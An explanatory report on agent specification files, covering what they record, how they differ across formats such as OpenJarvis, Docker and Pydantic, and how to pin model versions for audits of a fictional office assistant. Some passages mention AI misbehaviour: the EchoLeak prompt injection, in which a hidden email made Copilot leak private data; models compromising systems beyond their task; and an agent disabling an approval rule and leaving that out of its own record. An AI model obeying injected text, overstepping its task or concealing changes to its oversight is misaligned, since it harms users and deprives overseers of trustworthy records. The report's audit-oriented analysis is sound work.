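# Agent specification files: reproducing and auditing a deployed AI assistant from its configuration

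## What a specification file is and what an auditor wants from it

An agent specification file is a text file that software uses to build an AI assistant. It usually lists the language model to use, the instructions the model receives, the tools it may call and the limits on its work, in a format that both people and programs can read, such as YAML, JSON or TOML. Developers write these files so that they can store, compare and share an assistant's set-up. Some also expect the file to help later readers, such as an auditor, or an owner who has to explain what the assistant was supposed to do.

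### Agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools, carries out each tool call the model produces, returns the result, and calls the model again until a rule ends the run. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop and the tools as equally necessary, because a system with no loop answers once and stops, and one with no tools cannot affect anything outside its own text window.

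The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as determining, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components and illustrates them with an agent that does research in a web browser. The agent's permission model lets it search and read freely, but requires the user's approval before it signs in, uploads a file or submits a form. Its sandbox, a technical barrier, confines it to certain web domains and one project folder. The distinction matters because the two can fail separately. For example, an agent inside a working sandbox can still delete a file without authorisation.

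Harnesses also change results considerably, so an auditor who knows only which model an assistant used knows rather little about the assistant. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though that comparison did not equalise computing effort. A better-controlled experiment kept the model and the 169 programming tasks fixed and changed only a package of harness settings; the number of tasks completely solved rose from 43 to 72. Safety results change too. In preliminary tests by OpenAI, its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside the assigned task could be more than a hundred times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in the company's research set-up.

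### A file in place of a program

A developer can assemble a harness in ordinary program code, with statements that connect to a model, attach tools and start the loop. To learn what set-up results, a reader has to follow the program, including any branch that picks a cheaper model at busy hours or fetches a setting from somewhere else. A declarative file lists the wanted result and leaves the construction steps to a library. Pydantic's *Agent Specs*, the documentation for one such format in the Python programming language, describes files as short as this:

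```yaml
model: anthropic:claude-opus-4-6
instructions: Sort the office mail and draft replies.
capabilities:
  - WebSearch
```

One line of Python loads the file and returns an agent. Similarly, the AgentFactory component in Microsoft's Agent Framework turns YAML text into an agent.

Each setting has a known place in the file, which helps later readers. They can compare two versions line by line, and even someone who cannot program can see which model and tools the developer chose. But a file can express only what its format has fields for, and its meaning depends entirely on the library that interprets it. Pydantic's format has optional fields for how often to retry a failed tool call, how long a tool may run and when to stop. The four lines above omit all of these, so the library's default values apply. The loop is part of the library's code, and no field describes it.

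### An office assistant in September

In this invented example, a small accounting firm has used an office assistant since 1 September 2026. The assistant reads incoming mail, files it, drafts replies and sends the routine ones. The firm's owner set it up with a single specification file, which lists the model, the program that runs the model, the instructions, the mail tools, the store where the assistant keeps notes on correspondents, and a rule on whether the assistant may change with use. In December a client complains that on 17 September the assistant sent a reply containing another client's fee. The owner must now show what she had set the assistant up to do on that day. She still has the file, but it was last saved in November, so it may differ from the version in use on 17 September.

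*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with nearly the same event in a larger company. An agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper distinguishes accountability, the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible, from auditability. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for anyone to determine this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" in much the same sense and asks that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards.

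At the accounting firm, an auditor wants to know what the owner set the assistant up to do, which settings were in force when it handled the client's message, what it did, and who has changed the setup, when, and with whose permission.

People often ask several of these at once. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a developer's report on a tool that records agent runs, gives the example of a compliance officer whose auditor wants to know which model processed a certain person's data on 15 March. The auditor is asking about an event, but the question sounds like one about the set-up, and the officer might well open the specification file to answer it. The file gives the right answer only if the program that loaded it didn't change the model's name, and if that name referred to the same model in March as it does now.

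### Three records

The declared configuration is what the specification file contains. The effective configuration consists of the settings a run uses after the software has filled in defaults, applied overrides and looked up whatever the file refers to. The trace is the log of one run. It records the model's inputs and outputs, and each tool call with its result.

Suppose the complaint depends on whether the assistant should have asked for approval before it wrote to a client. Only the declared configuration shows whether the owner wanted it to ask. A list of the settings in force on 17 September might show that approval was off, but by itself it would not show whether the owner, a default or another program had set it that way.

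An auditor needs the effective configuration to tell whether an approval rule was active that morning. The file isn't enough, because the settings can change when it is loaded. In Pydantic's library, the calling program can replace the file's model name and add its own instructions after the file's. The instructions may also contain placeholders, such as one for the user's name or role, that the software fills in at run time. The trace isn't enough either, because a message sent without a request for approval could mean that the rule was off or that it was on but exempted that kind of message.

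Only the trace records what the assistant wrote and to whom. Its usefulness depends on how much of the run it covers. Nian and colleagues extend their example with an agent that first attempts a different email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a human's approval on the second attempt. A log containing only the database query and the final email would make it look as if nothing had gone wrong. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) lists what a fuller record typically includes: the configuration of the environment, what the agent observed, what it did, the state that resulted at each step, the timing, and how the run ended.

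Records meant to hold the effective configuration can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. For the runs on Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. But the software had left temperature out of its requests, so the provider's default applied. Anyone rebuilding those runs from the logs would therefore use a different configuration from the one that was sent.

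None of the three records reliably shows who changed the set-up. Comparing the November file with a September copy would show which lines differ, but not who edited them or on what authority. Showing that requires a history of changes, for which Gertler and colleagues propose a separate log. It would record only what they call material changes, meaning changes to the model, to the harness, or to the ability to retain and reverse changes, and would leave out ordinary outputs and tool calls.

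An auditor also has to decide whether to believe the records. Seyedkazemi Ardebili objects to ordinary logs because anyone can edit them, so a doctored trace looks just like a genuine one. The same is true of a specification file in a shared folder.

In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, tried to diagnose this flaw, known as EchoLeak, from public sources. They could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter the malicious input, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they wanted activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences with a log of changes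 to them. A specification file would have supplied part of the documentation but none of the logs.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

An owner who has no trace may hope to reproduce the September assistant and watch what it does. Whether that would help depends on what she means by "reproduce".

Configuration reproduction means rebuilding the same set-up, whether or not it gives the same outputs. *StructAgent* (2026) uses this standard for an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Its software saves a file with the model aliases, step budget, screen size and memory settings of each run. Repeated runs do not match bit for bit, because the desktop software and the remotely served model both vary between runs, so the paper calls for matched configurations and enough logs to inspect each result.

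Behavioural reproduction means getting results from a rebuilt agent that match the original's within a stated statistical margin. The hard part is choosing what to match. One of Khatchadourian's configurations, Claude Sonnet 4 on data-repair tasks, ran three times on each of 50 cases. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a faulty record, but only one also called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. For the accounting firm, that call could determine whether anyone had a chance to catch a mistake.

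The rate at which all runs agree also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time, then *k* runs all agree with probability 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*. That is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, with no change in the agent. An agreement figure therefore means little without the number of runs.

Margins can also be too loose to test anything. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that developers commit to a level of reproducibility. For the statistical level, it sets a minimum score for how closely the characters of two outputs match: 0.98 for agents that write code and 0.10 for agents that write prose. It also reports an average score of 0.114 between models from different providers. That is above the prose threshold, which would cover an assistant that answers mail, so on these figures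 a different company's model would, on average, pass as a faithful copy.

Exact replay means getting the same output from the same input, token for token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model replays exactly when it runs on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed. On shared servers, a model's output varies even at temperature zero, because rounding depends on the order of arithmetic operations, which depends partly on how many requests the server processes together. The firm's chance of exact replay therefore depends on where its model ran.

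Another way to get identical output is to avoid running the model. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores every response from the model and the tools, and on replay it returns the stored response whenever the same request recurs. This reconstructs a past run faithfully, but it doesn't test what the model would do if asked again, and it works only if the system recorded the run.

A fresh run of the rebuilt assistant is therefore weak evidence of what happened on 17 September. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that providers change their models and calls such a run "a new experiment, not a reproduction". That seems right for establishing what happened, but rebuilding is more useful for finding out why. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the exact model version, random seed and temperature chiefly so that they can re-create an incident and test explanations of it.

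### The claim and the objection

The claim to be tested is that one file makes an assistant inspectable, rebuildable and auditable, though few of its supporters put it so plainly. *OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), is a design for assistants that run on personal devices, and it describes a single specification that people can version, share and evaluate. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, lists governance among the purposes of its own format. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, by Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025), goes furthest, stating that one definition run on several frameworks ensures "consistent behavior and reproducibility". This claim about behaviour needs more support than a claim that a file can rebuild the same configuration.

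Because software builds the assistant from a specification file, the file cannot go out of date in quite the way a separately written manual can. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating descriptions from configuration for this reason. They also cite the software bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components, as evidence that even partial disclosure can make a supply chain auditable, so an incomplete specification file can still be useful.

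The objection is that the file records intentions and omits what decides behaviour. Nian and colleagues observe that an inspector can examine code and configuration before deployment but cannot learn from them what a later run did. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction between a contract, its term for a written specification of required behaviour, and the trace, which records what happened. Even a line that looks like a rule may not be enforced. Pydantic's format lets a developer specify the structure of the agent's answer, but the documentation warns that the library does not check the answer against the required fields; the model receives the structure only as an instruction. Gertler and colleagues, though interested in better descriptions, warn that a snapshot taken at release becomes outdated when someone changes the tools or permissions separately, and that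 an agent able to switch off an approval rule could also leave that change out of its own record.

Both sides agree that the accounting firm would need a trace to show what the assistant sent. They disagree about the owner's task, which is to show what she had set the assistant up to do. If she can find the September text of the file, and the names in it still refer to the same model and tools, the file may give her most of the evidence she needs, unless something outside the file changed the settings that morning.

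## Writing the whole assistant into one file

A specification file can help the accounting firm's owner only if its format has a field for the setting in dispute, and formats differ widely in what they cover. OpenJarvis, Stanford's design for assistants on personal devices, has a format that is among the broadest. It includes fields for the program that runs the model and for the rule by which the assistant learns. Most other formats lack at least one of these.

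### The five parts of an OpenJarvis file

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, divide an assistant into Intelligence, Engine, Agents, Tools and Memory, and Learning.

Intelligence is the language model. The file gives the model's name and can give the location of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Other fields set the temperature, the maximum output length and the quantization format. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but usually loses some quality.

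The engine is the program that loads the weights and computes the output. OpenJarvis works with several, including Ollama, which is simple to set up on a home computer, and vLLM, which can handle many requests at once on data-centre hardware.

The Agents part covers the loop and the instructions. The simplest type of agent answers once and stops. A ReAct agent cycles through reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, while a CodeAct agent acts by writing small programs for the harness to run. Some types work only when a person calls them, but others run continuously and respond to events, as the accounting firm's assistant does when mail arrives. An auditor can therefore use this part of the file to check whether the assistant could act without a person calling it.

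Tools and Memory lists what the agent can reach, such as web search, files or a calendar, and the kind of database it uses to keep information between sessions. Learning sets whether and how the software may revise the other four parts based on past runs.

The paper separates these because people choose them separately. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, runs in either Ollama or vLLM, and both programs run many other models. If one field held both choices, a reader comparing two versions of a file could mistake a move to a new computer for a change of model. Similarly, a web search tool works in either a ReAct loop or a CodeAct loop. Removing the tool changes what the assistant can do, while switching loops changes how it does the work.

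The paper's evidence for the division comes from automated searches for better settings, in which treating two of the parts as one lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 9.7 percentage points. That doesn't make it the right division for an audit, and one assumption behind it could mislead an auditor. The paper treats engine changes as affecting speed and energy use but not accuracy, and reports no accuracy figures for them. But one of its examples, a different routine for computing with quantized weights, could well change what the model writes.

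### Two printed files

The paper includes an example file for a Mac Mini with 24 GB of memory. The file is in TOML format, where a name in square brackets starts a section and each line below it sets one value. The comments after the # signs are not in the original.

```toml
[intelligence]
default_model = "gemma4:4b-it"     # Google's Gemma 4, about 4 billion parameters
quantization = "fp16"              # 16 bits per weight
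max_tokens = 4096                  # longest output per call

[engine]
default = "ollama"                 # program that runs the model

[agent]
default_agent = "simple"           # answers once
max_turns = 10                     # limit on rounds of tool calls
tools = "think, calc, web_search"

[tools.storage]
default_backend = "sqlite"         # database file on the same machine

[learning]
enabled = false                    # no revision from past runs
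```

A second file describes a workstation with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory.

| Part | Mac Mini file | Workstation file |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Gemma 4, 4 billion parameters, 16-bit | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters, 8-bit |
| Engine | Ollama | vLLM |
| Agents | Answers once | Writes code in several steps |
| Tools and Memory | Three tools, SQLite | A larger set of tools |
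| Learning | Off | On: a larger model proposes edits to the file |

The two files differ in all five parts, though the caption describes them as "the same personal AI system" on different hardware. Elsewhere the paper cites them to show that only the model and engine sections need to change with the hardware. For an auditor, they hardly describe the same system, since one assistant answers once and never learns, while the other writes code in several steps and has its settings revised as it goes.

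The limit of ten turns in the Mac Mini file probably has no effect. OpenJarvis' *Configuration*, the documentation for the format, says the limit applies to the "orchestrator", a different type of agent. The "simple" agent takes a single turn, so a reader who took the line at face value would wrongly conclude that the assistant could make ten rounds of tool calls.

The hardware appears only in the figure's headings. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explain in their introduction to the project that a set-up command inspects the computer and recommends an engine. The documented format, however, has no field for the computer itself. This matters for the workstation, because its model's 122 billion parameters take up about 122 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, more than the 80 GB listed in the heading. To run the model, vLLM would have to spread it over several processors or keep part of it in main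 memory, and the OpenJarvis file has no field for either arrangement.

### Lines left out and fields that do not exist

Someone who finds no instructions in the Mac Mini file cannot conclude that the assistant had none, because only part of the file is shown. According to its caption, the figure omits the security settings, the links to personal data sources such as Gmail, and the connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of attaching outside tools to an agent. These could be the most important lines for the accounting firm. The security section, for example, contains the switch that makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it runs a tool.

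OpenJarvis also documents fields for the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the temperature, a fallback model and trace recording, none of which the printed file uses. All of them have defaults; trace recording, for example, is off unless the file turns it on.

The documented format lacks fields for some of what the paper says a spec contains. According to the paper, the engine section records the batch size and the cache settings, which govern how the engine shares its memory and computing time among requests. The documentation is presented as a complete reference but lists neither, and its only field for vLLM is a network address. It also has no field for tool descriptions, the short texts a model uses to work out when to use each tool. The paper and the documentation may describe different versions of the software, but the documented format has no version field to confirm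 this.

An auditor needs to know which kind of gap she has found. She can fill the first kind by asking for the full file and the second by finding the right release of OpenJarvis. She would need records from the engine to learn the batch size.

The documented format also offers little control over permissions. Gertler and colleagues would require separate entries for the sandbox and the permission model, but OpenJarvis documents a single confirmation switch for all tools. With that switch alone, the owner could not let the assistant send routine replies while making it ask about the rest.

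### Why the model's name is not enough

People often identify an assistant by its model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested what happens when the model stays the same and the rest changes, using OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two open-source personal assistants. They ran each assistant with its intended model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then with Qwen3.5-9B in its place. Finally they ran Qwen3.5-9B under an OpenJarvis file, adjusting the engine, agent and tool settings but not the model. One test was PinchBench, 23 tasks such as managing a calendar and handling email. The other was a set of 50 questions from GAIA, which call for web search and several steps of reasoning. These are the OpenClaw results, averaged over five runs:

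| Set-up | PinchBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenClaw with Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen3.5-9B | 88.4% | 41.5% |

The last two rows use the same model, yet the scores differ by 26 and 22 points, or about six PinchBench tasks and eleven GAIA questions. Hermes Agent's scores rise similarly, from 68.7% to 87.9% and from 22.4% to 40.8%. The paper acknowledges that five runs give little precision for differences below five points, but these differences are much larger.

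The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fields in the file. Moving from OpenClaw to OpenJarvis also replaced the program code around the model, so some of the gain may come from code that no file describes. In another table, the paper gives Qwen3.5-9B a PinchBench score of 96.8% in OpenJarvis before any optimisation, higher than the 88.4% it reports here for adjusted settings. It does not explain the difference or print the configuration for either result.

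The mobile-app test mentioned earlier comes from *SWE-Bench Mobile*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave four coding agents 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in Cursor, a commercial code editor, 8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, 4% in OpenAI's Codex and 2% in the open-source OpenCode.

The sixfold gap between Cursor and OpenCode is uncertain because it is based on six tasks against one. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in nine. The individual checks give firmer evidence, with the same model passing 28.1% of 449 checks in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode. These checks look for expected edits in the text of the code change and never run the app, so they don't show whether the feature works. OpenCode cost more per task ($9.33 against $3.50)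 but took about eight minutes, compared with fifteen for Cursor.

A harness that suits one model may not suit another. GPT-5.1 completed three tasks in OpenCode, one in Cursor and none in Codex. Those numbers are too small to rank the harnesses, but they conflict with the paper's statement that the commercial agents consistently did better. A useful record therefore has to identify which model ran in which harness.

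### How other formats divide the work

In Open Agent Specification, which Amini and colleagues at Oracle tried on four frameworks, the file is a collection of components. Each component has an identifier and a type, such as agent, model configuration or tool. A writer can define a model once and refer to it elsewhere with the marker `$component_ref:` and the model's identifier. A change to the definition then reaches every agent that uses the model, but a reader has to follow the references to see what any one agent contains.

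A component can also be a flow, which is a chart of steps joined by control and data connections. Control connections set which step may come next, and data connections carry the output of one step to the input of another. The accounting firm could use a flow in which the assistant drafts a reply, checks whether it mentions a fee and, if so, stops for the owner's approval. An auditor could then find the approval step in the file itself, whereas in an ordinary agent the only sign of it might be a sentence in the instructions. A flow is less flexible than an ordinary agent because it handles only the cases its writer included.

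The Oracle format also sorts tools by whether they run in the agent's own environment, on the user's side, on a remote service, or through an MCP server. An auditor can therefore tell where to look for a tool's logs. The format excludes program code for security, so the file lists a tool's name, inputs and outputs but not how it works.

Pydantic's format is smaller, requiring only a model name, and tools are added through a list of "capabilities", each with its own options. The example file in Microsoft's *Declarative Agents* is smaller still, with a name, a description, instructions and a model. Its model identifier is `=Env.AZURE_OPENAI_MODEL`, which tells the software to read the name from a setting on the computer, so the file alone doesn't show which model the agent used.

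Docker, whose software packages and runs other programs, has the most detailed format of the four. Docker's *Configuration Overview* describes separate sections for models, agents, document search, MCP servers and permissions. The permission rules can, for example, allow every tool whose name begins with `read_` and block shell commands that request administrator rights. Such rules come closer to what the accounting firm needs than a single switch does.

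| Format | Model | Engine | Agent loop | Tools and memory | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJarvis | Name, weights, sampling | Name and address | Type of loop, prompt, turn limit | Tool list, type of database | Own section |
| Open Agent Specification | Model component | Connection details only | Agents and flows | Four kinds of tool; memory | No field |
| Pydantic | Provider, name, settings | No field | Instructions, retries, stopping rule | Capabilities; no memory field | No field |
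| Microsoft's examples | Name | Connection details only | Instructions | None shown | None shown |
| Docker | Provider, name, settings | Provider and address | Instructions, limits, hand-offs | Tools, memory, document search | No field |

Outside OpenJarvis, the engine appears as an address or not at all. A practical reason is that a firm renting a model from a cloud provider does not choose the engine and usually can't find out which one the provider uses. But when a firm runs a model on its own computer, the omission loses information that the firm could have recorded.

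A missing learning field is easier to misread. In the Mac Mini file, `enabled = false` declares that the learning system should stay off. A Docker file has no such line whether or not some other program retrains the model or rewrites the instructions, so the missing line is not evidence that the assistant stayed the same.

### One file or several

Long instructions make a configuration file awkward to edit, so Docker's *Agent Configuration* lets the writer keep them in a separate file and put only its path in the main one. Two people can then work on the prompt and the tool settings without overwriting each other's changes, and a mistake in the prompt cannot break the YAML.

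Each extra file is one more thing a later reader has to find. If the owner kept the September configuration but overwrote the prompt file, she has lost the instructions that went with it. Docker partly solves this by copying the text of the instruction file into the published version when a developer publishes an agent. That seems the best compromise, since people can edit separate files and keep a single one for the record.

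It does not cover everything, however, because Docker has another field, `add_prompt_files`, which adds further text at the start of every turn. The software looks for each named file in the folder where the agent is running, then in the folders above it, and also in the user's home folder, and skips any file it can't find. The same configuration can therefore give an agent different instructions on two computers, or on one computer at different times, because edits to the files take effect without a restart.

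Formats also differ in how they handle instructions supplied both inline and in a separate file. Docker treats this as an error. OpenJarvis uses the inline text, so an auditor could read a rule about client confidentiality in the prompt file and not realise that the assistant never received it.

### Fields and sentences

A fixed schema lists the allowed fields and their values. This gives each setting one place and one meaning, but the schema can't express settings its designers didn't foresee, whereas prose can. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* puts most of a harness's policy into prose, including the stages of the work, when to check a result and when to stop. A model reads the document and follows it to direct other agents.

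The documents are short. For one harness that repairs software, 2,900 tokens of prose replaced 60,100 tokens of code and related material. The prose version solved 73% of the test problems and the code version 67%. On desktop tasks, the prose version scored 46.3% and the code version 47.1%. So prose can direct an agent about as well as code, and it is far easier to read. But the scores measure only whether the agent finished the tasks, not whether it followed each rule. In some desktop tasks, the agent used a typed command where the original harness would have clicked through a program, because the result met the same test of completion. The paper keeps testing and sandboxing in code, where behaviour needs to be exact and repeatable.

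In Docker's format, a writer can forbid file changes by putting "do not change any files" in the instructions or by setting `readonly: true`. The setting removes every tool that lacks a read-only label before the run begins, so the model cannot call them. This protection depends on the tools being labelled correctly. If the rule appears only in the instructions, the tools remain available and the model must comply for the rule to hold. Gertler and colleagues make the more general point that instructions are only text the model sees, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

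An owner who expects an audit should therefore use fields, wherever the format has them, to record limits on what the assistant may do, and keep prose for tone and judgement. Many of the rules that matter most to a small firm will still end up in prose, because none of these formats has a built-in field for a rule such as "never mention one client's fee to another".

### What validation catches

Software can check the file against the schema before building an agent. The most basic check finds missing or ill-typed values, such as a Pydantic file with no model or a word where a number is required. In Amini and colleagues' format, an agent must contain a model and a flow must have a starting step. The writer must also list each component's inputs and outputs, even where the software could work them out. This makes files longer, but it allows the software to compare the written list with the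 one it works out and report a mismatch.

Docker also reports an error at start-up if an agent uses a named model that the file does not define, or if the computer lacks a required access key. It rejects unknown section names too, which catches many spelling mistakes.

Checking only types misses many errors. The Mac Mini file lists a tool called `calc`, but the paper's table of tools and the documentation both call it `calculator`. The file also sets `quantization` to `fp16`, which is not among the values the documentation accepts. Both entries are strings, so a schema that required only text would accept them, while one that listed the permitted values would flag them.

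Validation can also pass a setting that has no effect. Docker lets an agent hand its work to an outside coding program such as Claude Code, which has its own tools. If the file also lists tools for that agent, Docker ignores them without a warning, so the file passes validation with the wrong list of tools.

Gaps can open up inside the instructions as well. Suppose the accounting firm's file contained this line:

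```yaml
instruction: Ask ${env.OWNER} before you send a reply about fees.
```

Docker replaces the marker with the value of the computer's `OWNER` setting. If that setting is undefined, Docker inserts nothing, and the model receives "Ask before you send a reply about fees." The omission is harmless here, though the instruction no longer identifies the person to ask. A missing client name or spending limit could change a rule's meaning entirely. Docker does stop with an error when the undefined setting is used in a model's name or address.

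A schema cannot check whether a complete instruction is a good one. "Be careful with confidential information" passes every check, but *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* regards phrases like "be careful" as weak policy because they do not define observable behaviour. "Before sending, compare every amount in the reply with this client's own folder" is better because a trace could show whether the assistant opened the folder.

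A prompt that looks thorough can also complete fewer tasks than a plain one. Tian and colleagues tried twelve prompts with one coding agent and one model. A plain three-sentence prompt completed five of the 50 tasks. A "comprehensive" prompt, which told the agent to analyse the requirements, identify the affected files, plan and consider unusual cases, completed two. But it passed slightly more of the individual checks, 22.7% against 19.3%, so the experiment doesn't establish that short prompts are better. The results suggest that an owner can't judge an instruction just by reading it and has to test it on sample messages before the assistant writes to a client.

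## Fixing the exact versions of what the file names

A specification file consists mostly of names. `gemma4:4b-it` refers to several gigabytes of model weights, `ollama` to a program with frequent new releases, and `prompts/office.md` to whatever text that file holds today. The accounting firm's owner could find the exact September text of her specification and still rebuild a different assistant, because someone has since changed what one of the names refers to.

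Pinning replaces a name in the file with an identifier of one exact version. How much this helps depends on who holds the named item. The assistant's owner can keep a copy of a model that runs on her own computer, but not of one she rents.

### Digests and signatures

The strongest identifier is a digest, which a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated number. Two files could share a digest, but finding a second file that matches a given one would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. If the owner recorded the digest of her instructions on 1 September, she can compute the digest of any old copy she finds, and a match shows that the text is the same.

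An owner who kept the digest but lost the file could check whether a copy of the September instructions was genuine, but she couldn't recreate the instructions from the digest. Gertler and colleagues therefore require developers to keep the file behind every digest they publish, so that an authorised auditor can look it up.

A digest also carries no date, so the owner could compute one in December and label it "September". Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) had this problem with the research plan for *SchemaCaps*, their study of changing agent tools. They computed the plan's digest on 29 September 2026, before they collected their data, but did not deposit it with a third party, so readers must trust them about the order of events. The owner can avoid this by sending each new digest to her auditor on the day she computes it.

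A signer computes a digital signature from the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly these contents. It does not show that the contents are safe or, without a trusted timestamp, when the person signed. A model usually comes as many files, so the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool computes a digest for each file and signs the whole list. The firm could check the publisher's signature on a model to confirm that it had received the publisher's weights, while the owner's signature on the specification would support her claim to have approved it.

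Neither method improves what it identifies. *Lesson in Kubelings*, an iximiuz Labs course on running packaged software, says that a digest "freezes identity, not quality". A program with a security flaw keeps that flaw until someone changes the pin.

### Models and engines on the firm's own computer

Ollama identifies a model by a name and an optional tag, separated by a colon. The tag defaults to `latest`, according to Ollama's *API* documentation. A tag is a label that the publisher can move to a new version. Publishers can also move the tags on container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Chainguard's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the latest tag*, a guide from a seller of such images, warns that a developer whose build breaks after a tag moves has no record of which version to go back to.

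Even a tag that looks specific can be ambiguous. In *Site problem for ollama pull*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user wanted version 6 of a model from a collection that also contained version 5. Both came in the same 8-bit format, `Q8_0`, and the site's suggested command identified the file only by that format. The site picked one of the two files without a warning. Another user compared digests to see which file each command selected, and found that the full filename led to version 6.

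The owner can get the digest from Ollama. Ollama's *List models* describes a request that returns the digest, size and quantization level of every model on the computer. The sample reply lists a Gemma 3 model with the level `Q4_K_M`, which uses between four and five bits per weight. The level is also worth recording because it can be checked against the file. The Mac Mini file described earlier declares 16 bits per weight, so if Ollama listed `Q4_K_M` for its model, the assistant would be running a far more compressed model than declared. A digest would also clear up the model's name, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues write as `gemma4:4b-it` in the file but Gemma4-E4B in their table of models.

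Ollama's documented name format has no place for a digest, so the owner should use the digest to check a copy, not rely on it to download one. Docker's software accepts a digest in a download command, and Docker promises that the command will fetch exactly that version. With either tool, the publisher can delete the version from its site, though the firm's own copy of the weights would still work.

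The engine's version also needs to be fixed. `default = "ollama"` names a program but not a release, and a later release may compute or format things differently. Adding the release number narrows the choice, and a digest of the installer identifies the exact build. Package managers such as Nix already fix versions this way. The Nix recipe for Ollama contains the release number, a digest of that release's source code and another digest for the outside code it depends on. The firm can also keep a copy of the installer in case the developers stop offering it.

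### Models that the firm rents

When a provider runs the model, the firm has no access to the weights, so it cannot compute a digest of them. It has to rely on the provider's model names, some of which can later refer to a different version.

OpenAI updates which model version the name `chat-latest` refers to, and its *Changelog* records such updates on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If the office assistant used `chat-latest` on 17 September, it used the August version, and anyone who rebuilt it in December from the same file would get a model two updates newer. A file can instead name a snapshot, which OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as a way to lock in a specific version. Snapshot names often end in a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

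However, the date in a model's name is not a reliable guide to whether the name is fixed. Anthropic used to give each snapshot a dated name and also offer a shorter alias. Anthropic's 2025 *Models overview* explained that the company usually moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, the short name is itself the snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. An auditor therefore has to know the provider's rule to tell that `claude-sonnet-4-5` can move but `claude-sonnet-4-6` can't.

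A fixed model name guarantees the same weights but not the same serving software. Anthropic warns that it can change that software without changing a model's name, and OpenAI did so on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. An assistant that used either model to read scanned invoices might have read the same invoice differently the next day, even though its specification file had not changed.

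Pinning also doesn't keep a model available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It has scheduled both `gpt-5` and the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the snapshot's date. Preview models can have dated names too. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists seven dated snapshots, most of them previews, due to shut down on 23 July 2026.

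In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If the accounting firm had used that model, nobody could have tested it through Anthropic's own service by the time the client complained in December. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so the owner might still find it there. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models available again, but the firm can't run the preserved weights now.

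Requests to a retired Claude model fail, which makes the problem obvious. Other services replace the model automatically. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a site that monitors announcements of such changes, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o deployments to start on 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement date. A firm with such a deployment could start getting answers from a different model without having edited its specification file.

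The version of the provider's interface also matters. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. A configuration written in September that sets the temperature might therefore fail in December, even though its model is still available, unless the software requests the older interface version.

### Stored prompts and search indexes

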